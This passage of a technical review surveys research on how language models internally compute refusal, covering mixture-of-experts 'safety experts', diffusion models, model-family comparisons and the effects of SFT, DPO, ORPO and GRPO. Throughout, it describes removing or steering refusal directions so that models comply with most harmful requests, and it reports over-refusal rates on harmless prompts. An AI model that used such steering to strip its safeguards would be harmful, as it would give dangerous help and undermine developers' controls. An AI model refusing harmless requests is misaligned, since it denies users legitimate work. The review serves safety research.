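y = sum over the chosen experts of p × expert(x)

If a layer has four experts with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the router keeps the top two, the layer's output is 0.5 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. The other two experts don't run on that token.

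A mixture-of-experts model could compute refusal in a few experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts are less polysemantic than the neurons in dense layers, meaning each responds to fewer unrelated things. *SAFEx* (2025) and other work identified "safety experts", which routers choose more often for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. If those experts produced refusals, mixture-of-experts models would have a refusal mechanism that dense models lack.

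Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested this idea on GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. They first steered the models with the ordinary method, a difference in means computed from a layer's full output, and the models complied with 66 to 94 percent of harmful requests, depending on the model and system prompt. A single direction can therefore control refusal even in models that use routing, as Cristofano's transfer results also suggest.

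Marbut and colleagues then computed directions from the outputs of individual experts. Steering with the best expert from any layer reached 78 percent of the full-layer compliance rate on average. Steering with the best expert at the layer and token position that worked best for the full-layer method reached 54 percent. If refusal were concentrated in one layer, the best expert in both searches should have come from that layer. They conclude that refusal is spread unevenly through these models and does not come from one unified mechanism.

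The averages overstate the effect of single experts. Each percentage is a ratio of compliance rates, which include harmful requests the models already complied with before any steering. By the same calculation, the unmodified models would average 27 percent. Results also varied widely between models. At the fixed location, steering a single expert in OLMoE produced almost as much compliance as steering the full layer, while in Mixtral it produced no more than the unmodified model showed. All three models use routers and experts, so that design alone does not determine how concentrated refusal is.

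Marbut and colleagues measured how much more often the router ranked each expert first on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. This difference poorly predicted an expert's steering score, with correlations from −0.35 to 0.32 across nine combinations of model and system prompt. GPT-OSS was the only model in which the supposed safety experts steered better than experts picked at random from the rest.

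One explanation is that a router's first choice matters less than it seems. GPT-OSS uses four of its 32 experts for each token and weights them almost equally. Together the four receive about 15 percent of the routing probability, compared with 12.5 percent under an even split across all 32. Another possibility is that routing reflects harm recognition more than refusal. Marbut and colleagues note that *SAFEx* separates experts that detect harm from experts that produce the refusal, and they may mostly have measured the experts that detect harm.

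System prompts also changed the result. At the fixed location, expert-level steering reached 76 percent of the full-layer rate without a system prompt but only 46 percent with one containing safety instructions. The rest of the signal comes from attention or earlier layers. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention handles refusals based on system prompt instructions, while the experts store refusals learned in training. They did not isolate attention to test this.

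A dense model might divide the computation of refusal in the same way. Weng and colleagues found a related split between attention and MLP blocks in dense models. Marbut and colleagues showed that refusal in these three models is not confined to a small set of safety experts, but they had no dense model with matching training for comparison. So their results do not show that routing caused the spread, since a dense MLP block cut into 32 pieces might look just as scattered.

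### Refusal in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models generate text differently from standard transformers. Llama produces tokens one at a time, from left to right. A masked diffusion model such as LLaDA starts with an answer that is entirely blank. At each step it predicts a word for every blank, keeps some of those words, and leaves the rest blank for the next step. It can therefore choose a word near the end of the answer before one near the beginning. Its attention also runs in both directions, so how it processes a token can depend on later tokens.

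In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) looked for a refusal direction in two versions of LLaDA and a related model, MMaDA. Both LLaDA models normally refused at least 97 percent of harmful requests, but removing a single direction almost ended the refusals. The basic finding of Arditi and colleagues therefore also holds for a very different way of generating text.

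Architecture clearly affects where the refusal direction can be found. In a left-to-right model, the template tokens before the user's request cannot contain information about it, because attention reaches only backward. LLaDA's attention runs in both directions, so those tokens can contain information about the request, and they gave a direction about as effective as those from the tokens after it.

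Refusal in these models also depends on timing. Shnaidman and colleagues found that interventions in the first few steps had much more effect than late ones. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, tracked the words that LLaDA and another diffusion model, Dream, predicted at each step. When the models refused, "sorry" and "can't" appeared mostly in the first 8 percent of steps. The models also predicted refusal words while generating 96 to 98 percent of unsafe answers, but kept them in only 2 to 4 percent of cases. In safe answers, these predictions lasted roughly three to four times as long, and the models nearly always kept them.

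Because a diffusion model can fill in any position first, the same study could separate when a refusal appears from where it appears. The researchers placed a short refusal in the blank answer before generation began, using the base version of LLaDA, which otherwise gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of harmful requests. The unsafe rate fell to 8 percent with the refusal at the start of the answer and to 42 percent with it three-quarters of the way through. A refusal placed early in generation therefore affects the rest of the answer even when it sits late in the text, though it has more effect at the start. This comparison is impossible in a left-to-right model, which always writes the start of the answer first.

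Harm signals follow a different schedule. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) measured how closely LLaDA's activations for the answer matched a harmfulness direction, and found that the match was weak in the early steps and grew stronger later. The measurement covered tokens in the answer, which has little content at first, so it may mainly track harmful text as the model writes it. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model decides to refuse before it recognizes harm.

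Shnaidman and colleagues applied LLaDA's refusal direction to Llama-3-8B, saw no measurable effect, and concluded that the two architectures represent refusal differently. But they did not first align the two models' coordinates, the step that let Bosco and Srinivasan transfer Llama's direction to Falcon-Mamba. Without that alignment, one would expect the same failure between any two separately trained models, including two with the same architecture.

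It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the network itself. LLaDA and Llama differ in their attention, their training objective and the order in which they generate text. Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues argue in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models* that the method of generating text plays a central role in safety behavior, separate from what the model has learned to represent. If they are right, some of the timing effects come from the generation method and not from how the network represents harm.

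A better comparison would start from one pretrained model. Developers can convert a left-to-right model into a diffusion model through further training, and *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares such models' circuits before and after conversion. It finds that the amount of reorganization depends on the task and that the converted models keep some of the original circuits. The same comparison for refusal would show whether a new way of generating text requires a new refusal mechanism. Because the conversion involves training, the comparison would not completely isolate the effect of design.

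### Contrasts between Llama, Qwen and other families

Many claims about architecture come from comparing families of ordinary transformers. *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) studied six small chat models, two each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families. The study recorded activations at the last token for harmful and harmless prompts and reduced them to a few dimensions with three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighboring points close together.

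The researchers then scored how well the two groups of prompts separated. After standardizing each dimension, they computed:

score = (average distance within a group − average distance between groups) / √D

D is the number of dimensions. A score of 0 means the groups overlap completely, and −1 means they form tight, well-separated clusters. The table shows how far through each network the best separation occurred.

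| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 4% | 21% | 21% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 14% | 7% | 64% |
| Bloom 560M | 21% | 96% | 92% |
| Bloom 3B | 20% | 93% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 75% | 56% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86% | 39% | 54% |

With PCA, Qwen2 separates the prompts early, Bloom early to midway, and Llama gradually and late. Hildebrandt and colleagues rely on these results to describe the families, and interpret the patterns as distinct strategies that depend on architecture. But the layer where refusal seems to emerge depends as much on the method of analysis as on the model, and the other methods order the families differently. Bloom's separation moves from the first quarter of the network to the last, and with UMAP the larger Qwen2 model peaks later than the larger Llama.

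They also argue that refusal is nonlinear, because t-SNE and UMAP separated the groups more clearly than PCA did. The best scores were between −0.60 and −0.89 with t-SNE and UMAP, and between −0.40 and −0.51 with PCA. This is weak evidence, because PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and these need not be the ones that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A linear probe can therefore separate the two groups even when they overlap in a PCA plot. t-SNE and UMAP also pull neighbors together, which can produce tighter clusters than the original activations contain.

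The study did not change any activations to test their effect on refusal, so the separation could reflect harm recognition or even differences in vocabulary, particularly in the first layer of the smaller Qwen2 model. As Hildebrandt and colleagues point out, the model families also received different kinds of safety training, so the models' design isn't the only possible cause of the differences between families.

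Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, did run interventions. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and looked for one axis for harm recognition and another for carrying out a refusal. To find the second, they ran prompts with and without the attention heads most involved in refusal. They then trained a classifier whose direction approximates this double difference:

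refusal axis ≈ (harmful, heads on − harmful, heads off) − (harmless, heads on − harmless, heads off)

The first bracket contains what those heads contribute on harmful prompts. Subtracting the second removes what they contribute regardless of the prompt. To interpret the resulting axis, Wu and colleagues projected it onto the vocabulary at the last layer, which shows the words it makes more likely. Llama's refusal axis pointed strongly toward words such as "legal", and Mistral's toward "warning". Qwen's pointed mostly toward fragments of computer code, with an occasional "NO". Wu and colleagues therefore describe Llama's refusal as explicit semantic control and Qwen's as latent distributed control.

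They also added the refusal axis to the activations for harmless prompts from the Alpaca and Guanaco datasets. They added the recognition axis to the activations for 100 prompts that could have an innocent or a harmful meaning.

| Measurement | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca prompts refused after adding the refusal axis | 96% | 42% | 18% |
| Guanaco prompts refused after adding the refusal axis | 64% | 6% | 28% |
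| Ambiguous prompts read as harmful after adding the recognition axis | 42% | 74% | 96% |
| Share of those harmful readings that led to refusal | 9.5% | 93.2% | 93.8% |

Without the added refusal axis, the models refused none of the harmless prompts, so Llama responded to its refusal axis much more strongly than Mistral and Qwen did. When Llama interpreted an ambiguous prompt as harmful, it usually wrote dark or harmful material with a warning, while Mistral and Qwen usually refused.

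The labels "explicit" and "distributed" fit the measurements less well. Mistral's refusal axis has readable words, like Llama's, but on Guanaco it had even less effect than Qwen's. On the ambiguous prompts, Mistral behaved almost exactly like Qwen. The models therefore group differently from test to test, which would be surprising if one design feature explained the results.

The evidence that Qwen's refusal is distributed is especially weak. The projection shows that Qwen's axis does not match ordinary refusal words, but not that refusal depends on many directions or components. The method may have isolated Qwen's refusal signal less cleanly, which would also explain why adding it had a smaller effect. Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal in older Qwen models with a single direction. All three models compared are also dense, left-to-right transformers, so their architectures do not differ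 by anything as large as a router or two-way attention.

### The same refusal training in three families

A stronger test is to give different model families the same safety training and check whether their internals still differ. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. The paper examines whether a model uses the same mechanism to decline questions it cannot answer and requests it should not answer.

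They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one set, every prompt asks for a phone number. The request for a fictional character's number calls for a refusal based on knowledge, while the request for a named neighbor's number calls for one based on safety. The two controls ask for the numbers of a national library and the building's management office. Since the wording barely changes within a set, differences in activation are less likely to come from vocabulary or topic.

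All three models then received supervised fine-tuning with the same methods and settings, first for knowledge refusals and then for safety refusals. For each type, Son and colleagues computed the difference in means between the refusal prompts and their controls. The peak cosine similarity between the two resulting directions was 0.70 to 0.79 in all three families, both before and after fine-tuning. A probe trained on safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy. This asymmetry appeared in every model, so the families organize the two kinds of refusal in much the same way.

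The models differ in which components produce the signal shared by both types of refusal. Son and colleagues scored each attention head by how much it added along the shared direction. In the retrained Llama and Qwen models, the five highest-scoring heads were concentrated at least 80 percent of the way through the network. In Gemma, they were spread between 12 and 60 percent. The paper describes Gemma's heads as lying in "middle and late layers", but that range runs from early layers to just past the middle. In all three models, switching off the top five heads weakened the shared signal more than switching off random heads did. Adding refusal directions to the activations also increased refusals less in Gemma than in the other two.

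The final safety training made the models behave more alike. Before it, they refused between 26 and 83 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and Gemma refused the most. Afterwards, the range was 15 to 32 percent. Gemma's important heads still lay in a different part of the network from the other models', which is the best evidence from family comparisons that something earlier than the final safety training influences refusal.

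But before this training began, Meta, Alibaba and Google had already taught the models to follow instructions and refuse requests, each with its own examples and methods. The extra training used a low learning rate and only three passes through the data, and it changed the cosine between the two refusal directions by no more than 0.05. It may have adjusted each model's existing refusal mechanism without replacing it. If so, Google's earlier post-training could explain the location of Gemma's heads, rather than Gemma's architecture or pretraining.

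The head analysis also covers only what the two kinds of refusal share. Heads that matter only for safety could be elsewhere, and five heads are a small part of any of these networks. Applying the same fine-tuning to the base models would remove the developers' post-training from the comparison. If the heads still appeared at different depths, the cause would be architecture, pretraining or chance, and separating those would require several training runs of each design on the same text.

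## The view that the post-training method shapes how refusal is computed

Researchers can also train copies of the same base model to refuse using different methods. If the method shapes how refusal is computed, a copy trained to imitate answers should compute refusal differently from one trained on comparisons between answers, even if both refuse the same requests.

### What each method rewards

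Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting an example answer, one token at a time. For a request x and an example answer y, training lowers:

SFT loss = −log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. Example refusals tend to open with the same few phrases, so a model can lower its loss on them by detecting words that are common in harmful requests and starting an apology. The loss doesn't use any examples of bad answers.

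Reasoning-augmented SFT uses the same loss as plain SFT but trains on longer answers, which first discuss whether the request is harmful and then refuse or help. The model learns to write out its judgment first, and later tokens can use that judgment through attention. This might spread the computation of refusal over many tokens, whereas plain SFT trains the model to decide whether to refuse by the end of the prompt.

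Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to one request, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. It also keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. For each answer, r measures how much more likely the model has become to give it:

r(y) = log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

DPO loss = −log σ(β [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Suppose β is 1, and the reference model gives a refusal a probability of 0.01 and a harmful answer a probability of 0.40. If training changes these to 0.02 and 0.20, then r is 0.69 for the refusal and −0.69 for the harmful answer, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22, even though the model is still ten times as likely to give the harmful answer as the refusal.

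Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, proved that DPO can reduce its loss in this way while the model still prefers the rejected answers. They showed that DPO, often treated as a shortcut to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is equivalent to it only under a condition that often fails in practice. Findings about DPO therefore do not automatically apply to RLHF.

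Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) joins imitation to comparison, while DPO has only the comparison, as *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) points out:

ORPO loss = SFT loss on y⁺ − λ log σ(log [odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻)])

The odds of an answer are p/(1 − p), with p averaged over the answer's tokens, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. ORPO has no reference model, so nothing in its loss keeps the model close to its starting point. Its imitation term could also make its results closer to SFT's than to DPO's. Consistent with this, *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports that a 2B vision-language model trained to decline questions the image could not answer refused at close to the same rate with ORPO as with SFT, and much less often with DPO.

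All of these methods learn from a fixed set of answers. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training and a scoring system rates them. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) describes the usual form of RLHF, in which developers first train a reward model to score answers and then adjust the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO needs an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops that network and, as *InvThink* (2025) explains, compares several answers to the same request:

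advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. If all four answers are equally unsafe, the model learns nothing from that request. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) addresses this problem by also training on a safe reference answer.

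Online methods can directly reinforce only answers that the model already gives at least occasionally, whereas SFT can teach an answer that the model would almost never have written. Online methods might therefore strengthen whatever already produces the model's occasional refusals.

### Small changes to the weights

The first detailed study of what preference training does inside a model examined toxic language, a simpler matter than refusal. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to produce fewer insults and obscenities. They relied on the fact that the output of an MLP block is a sum of fixed vectors v, each multiplied by a number m that depends on the input:

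MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

Each vector and its multiplier form one neuron. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to detect toxicity and found the vectors closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors made obscenities or insults more likely. Subtracting one of them at the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and nontoxic text then lowered the score to 0.208. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. The toxic vectors were still in place, but their multipliers had dropped. Tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers had added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the region where the toxic vectors become active. When Lee and colleagues enlarged that region for just seven toxic vectors, the score went back up to 0.458, which showed that the model still had the capacity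 to produce toxic text.

Lee and colleagues suggested that the training method explains this pattern. RLHF methods usually discourage a model from drifting far from its starting point, which favors many small changes over a few large ones. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no such restraint, and an earlier study of it found localized changes in late layers. However, Lee and colleagues did not train a model with SFT for comparison.

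In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three larger models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B). They set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO activations and left the rest of the model unchanged. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's effect. After DPO, slightly more than half of all MLP neurons pushed less toward toxicity than before, and the others pushed more.

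Many of the helpful neurons had vectors that point away from toxicity and had become more active. Setting all the helpful neurons to their new activations reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma. The test leaves out the neurons that changed for the worse, so its effect is probably somewhat inflated. The larger models also showed small, scattered changes, but they did not support the claim that DPO works mainly by making toxic neurons less active.

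Unlike these two studies, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with other training methods, using a small transformer and an artificial language. Each input combined a task with some text to perform it on, and safety depended on the combination, much as "design" is harmless with "a cycle" but not with "a bomb". The researchers first trained the model to carry out the tasks, then used SFT, DPO or unlearning to teach it to output a "null" token for unsafe combinations. Unlearning raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

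SFT, DPO and unlearning all made small changes to the MLP weights that acted mostly on unsafe inputs. The changes pushed those inputs in directions that the original weights hardly used, so the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. The clusters were further apart after DPO or unlearning than after SFT. Successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, and the weight changes barely affected these inputs.

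This looks more like a difference of degree than of kind. Jain and colleagues wrote the weights before safety training as W and the change as ΔW, and tested models with intermediate and exaggerated changes:

W_α = W + α ΔW

At α = 1 this is the safety-trained model. Raising α above 1 for the SFT model made it considerably harder to jailbreak without hurting its performance on safe inputs, so SFT had apparently changed the model in a useful way, but not by enough. DPO also separated the clusters more at a higher learning rate. Comparisons of methods can therefore reflect differences in how much each one changed the model. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they were comparing Meta's released base and chat versions, which differ by much more than one training method.

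### Comparisons that include reinforcement learning

Most comparisons that look inside models trained with online reinforcement learning have studied skills other than refusal. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions with either SFT or a variant of GRPO. They then searched for the attention heads that influenced the model's answers. The original model relied on 297 heads, about half of the total. After two passes through the data, the SFT model still used 59.0 percent of them, and the GRPO model used 72.5 percent. The gap was widest among the models that had learned the new task best, so slower learning alone does not explain why GRPO preserved more of the heads.

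This fits the idea that reinforcement learning reuses what a model already has. But the GRPO training began from the SFT model, so the experiment compares SFT alone with SFT followed by GRPO. It also used one small model and no harmful requests.

Different methods can also work through the same components, even when their results differ greatly. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares nine training recipes, based on GRPO, SFT and DPO, that start from the same checkpoint. It measures how well each model uses the text it is given when that text conflicts with what it learned in training. The GRPO recipes produced small gains, SFT on conflicting examples produced moderate ones, and DPO produced the largest, but the gains all came through machinery that the checkpoint already had.

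Training on written reasoning may change a model more. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that SFT on worked solutions to mathematics problems brought many new attention heads into use. About two-thirds of the attention heads and all of the MLP blocks in the original circuit stayed active.

Online methods also vary more between runs, so a single run is weaker evidence about them. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and with PPO, using three random seeds for each. The weight changes had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between DPO runs, but no more than 0.925 between PPO runs.

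### Three methods in three models

The most direct test of how the post-training method affects refusal is in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026). They trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with SFT, reasoning-augmented SFT and ORPO, producing nine models. The SFT data contained 16,000 ordinary requests from Alpaca and 4,000 safety-related ones from BeaverTails, both public datasets. For reasoning-augmented SFT, GPT-4o wrote chains of reasoning to accompany the answers. Training updated all the weights.

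Nguyen and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three base models, each method moved this direction away from its original orientation and away from the directions the other methods produced. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT in all three models. With three possible pairs, the same pair would be closest in all three models one time in nine by chance, so the agreement is suggestive but not conclusive. Resampling the prompts changed the directions very little, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models.

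The direction's size relative to the activations followed a less regular pattern. In Llama and Qwen, the SFT and ORPO directions were largest roughly 60 to 85 percent of the way through the network and then shrank, while the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT grew gradually. Gemma's ORPO direction kept growing into the last layers. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this difference is related to how Google trained Gemma, partly by having it imitate a larger model, but they did not test this.

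They then used activation patching to find which components affect refusal, pasting activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones. They measured d, the model's preference for a refusal word over a compliance word:

effect = (d_patched − d_harmful) / (d_harmless − d_harmful)

Suppose d is 6 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one. If patching a component lowers d to 2, the effect is 0.5, which means the component was contributing to refusal. If patching raises d to 8, the effect is −0.25, which means the component was suppressing refusal.

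Patching whole layers had the largest effect in late layers for every model and method. Nguyen and colleagues chose the five most important layers in each model and patched those layers' MLP blocks and leading attention heads separately. The table shows the most important components.

| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | one attention head in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP block in layer 31 (+0.90) | effect spread over several MLP blocks |
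| Gemma | heads and MLP blocks with similar effects (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLP blocks in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | much the same as SFT |
| Qwen | late MLP blocks that promote refusal | MLP block in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP block in layer 32 (+0.48) |

In Llama, the main influence moved from attention to MLP blocks as the method changed. The attention head that stood out under SFT still opposed refusal under the other two methods, but less strongly, with effects of −0.20 and −0.15. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated under every method. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO gave similar results, with no component standing out. Gemma's rankings under those two methods also changed when the researchers resampled the prompts, as expected when many components matter about equally.

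Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning-augmented SFT installs a distinct type of circuit, largely regardless of architecture. The table only partly supports this. MLP blocks dominate after reasoning-augmented SFT in all three models, but in Qwen they also dominate after the other methods. The strongest block promotes refusal in Llama but opposes it in Gemma and Qwen, whereas it should have the same effect in all three if the method installed one type of circuit.

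Some of the difference in directions may come from whether the models write reasoning before they refuse. After reasoning-augmented SFT, Gemma and Qwen consistently write reasoning first, while the SFT and ORPO models refuse immediately. The models are therefore about to write different things at the end of the prompt, and this alone could make the directions differ. This explanation fits Llama less well, because Llama often refused direct harmful requests without writing any reasoning, yet showed the same pattern.

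When Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction to the activations to make the models safer, the effect on general knowledge clearly depended on the base model. In Llama, adding the direction at moderate strength cut accuracy on general-knowledge questions from around 30 percent to between 0 and 4 percent, whichever method had trained the model. In Gemma, accuracy hardly changed under any of the three methods, even at twice that strength.

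The methods also produced different behavior. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to 2,000 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak set, and how often they refused 250 harmless prompts from XSTest.

| Training | Llama: unsafe | Llama: refused harmless | Gemma: unsafe | Gemma: refused harmless | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: refused harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
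| SFT | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Reasoning-augmented SFT | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the fewest unsafe answers in all three models, although according to a summary in the paper's appendix, reasoning-augmented SFT reduced them most. SFT caused the most refusals of harmless prompts in all three. That fits a result in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), where adding the base model's refusal direction made an SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B refuse 85 percent of inputs but had less effect on Meta's chat version, whose training included DPO.

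### How well the experiment isolates the method

SFT and reasoning-augmented SFT have the same training objective and differ only in their example answers, although Nguyen and colleagues describe their comparison as holding the base model, data and settings fixed and varying only the objective. Their most consistent finding, that reasoning-augmented SFT differs from the other methods, is therefore an effect of data. The added text comes from GPT-4o and contains explicit judgments about harm, so the model may also learn some of GPT-4o's standards.

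The ORPO comparison changes both the training objective and the data. ORPO requires a rejected answer for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues matched the 4,000 safety prompts with the original BeaverTails data and obtained 11,179 preference examples, instead of the 20,000 examples used for SFT. These pairs appear to come entirely from the safety data, while safety examples made up a fifth of the SFT set. With the reported batch size of 128 and three passes through the data, ORPO training also involved about 260 weight updates, compared with about 470 for SFT. ORPO's lower rate of unsafe answers could come from its comparison term, its more concentrated safety data, or both.

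A separate problem is that Qwen may already have been trained to refuse before the experiments. The paper lists Qwen3-8B among its base models but also calls it a reasoning model, with a thinking mode that the researchers turned on for reasoning-augmented SFT and off for the other two methods. A model with such a switch has already been through post-training. Before the new training, Qwen also gave unsafe answers to only 33.3 percent of prompts from StrongREJECT, another jailbreak test, compared with 65.5 percent for Llama and 72.1 percent for Gemma. If Alibaba had already taught this version to refuse, that could explain why MLP blocks dominated under every method, and the pattern would be weak evidence about Qwen's architecture.

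Chance may explain some of the smaller differences. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice on the same hardware and software, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from a refusal to an answer. Variation between training runs could be larger, and each combination of model and method seems to have been trained only once. The similarity of SFT and ORPO is more credible than the change from attention to MLP blocks, because the similarity recurred in three models and the change appeared only in Llama.

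The study also left out PPO and GRPO, because models generate their own training answers under those methods and the data could not stay matched. This is reasonable for a controlled experiment, but the results do not cover methods that are central to how large developers train their models. ORPO is not a substitute for them, since half of its loss is the SFT loss. That shared term may be why its refusal directions resemble those of SFT.

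### Changing only the example answers

If the contents of the example answers matter this much, changing them while keeping the training method fixed should also change how a model refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this with SFT on four base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They trained every version of a model on the same 1,024 ordinary examples and the same 256 harmful requests. They split each refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason for refusing, then kept, moved or removed each part.

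The table shows how often two of the models complied with harmful requests from the MaliciousInstruct test set and with harmless but suspicious-sounding ones from XSTest.

| Example refusals in training | Llama: harmful | Llama: harmless | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 2% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| Statement only | 2% | 48% | 1% | 56% |
| Reason, then statement | 4% | 60% | 2% | 60% |
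| Reason only | 6% | 71% | 6% | 75% |
| Reason that names the request | 5% | 80% | 8% | 83% |

Removing the stock statement nearly doubled the share of harmless requests that Llama answered, but made the model slightly less safe. The statement's wording was only part of the problem, since Llama answered only 44 percent of the harmless requests when Kim and Kim began every reason with "Thank you for asking!" instead. With fifteen different refusal statements, it answered 55 percent, more than with a single fixed one but still well below the share with no statement. A fixed opening of any kind seems to lead the model to link certain prompts with a certain reply.

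Kim and Kim showed this link more directly by adding the refusal statement only to training examples whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88 to 72 percent, while its compliance for three of the four other test words stayed about the same. They also removed words from harmless XSTest prompts to find which most affected Llama's choice of first token. The influential words carried the meaning of the request in 78 of 79 cases for the model trained on reasons alone, but in only 7 cases for the model trained on statements and reasons. In 48 of the second model's cases, the influential words were isolated risky words.

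OpenAI made a similar comparison with much larger resources. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained two models that shared an architecture, pretraining data and the rest of their post-training, and differed only in their safety training. One learned to decide whether to comply or refuse. The other learned to give the most helpful answer that stayed within OpenAI's safety rules, and its reinforcement learning stage used this reward:

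reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A very helpful but clearly unsafe answer might score 0.9 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal that suggests a safe alternative 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The reward therefore favors doing more than declining. The two models also learned from different example answers in an earlier SFT stage, so the comparison is between two complete approaches to safety training, not just two rewards.

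Yuan and colleagues tested both models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers to dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and was about as safe as the other model on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a plain refusal the lowest mark. But human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's rules also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. They judged 90 percent of its answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the other model's.

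These two studies control their training data better than most work on refusal mechanisms, but they mainly measure what the models write. *Objective Matters* (2026), which compares several training objectives on matched data, has the same limitation and describes its analysis as "empirical rather than mechanistic". This matters because different internal changes can produce the same behavior. For example, a model might score each request for harm and refuse anything above 5. If a harmless question about shooting a photo scores 4, the model answers it. Training could make the model refuse that question by raising the score to 6 or by lowering the threshold to 3. Raising the score changes harm recognition and lowering the threshold changes the decision to refuse, but a user would see the same refusal.

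Kim and Kim's results could mean that the stock statement taught Llama to treat "shoot" as a sign of harm, or that it taught Llama to refuse on weaker evidence. Frozen harm probes like those of Cao and colleagues could help distinguish these explanations. For OpenAI's pair, it is also unclear whether safe-completion training changed how the model recognizes harm or only what it writes afterwards.

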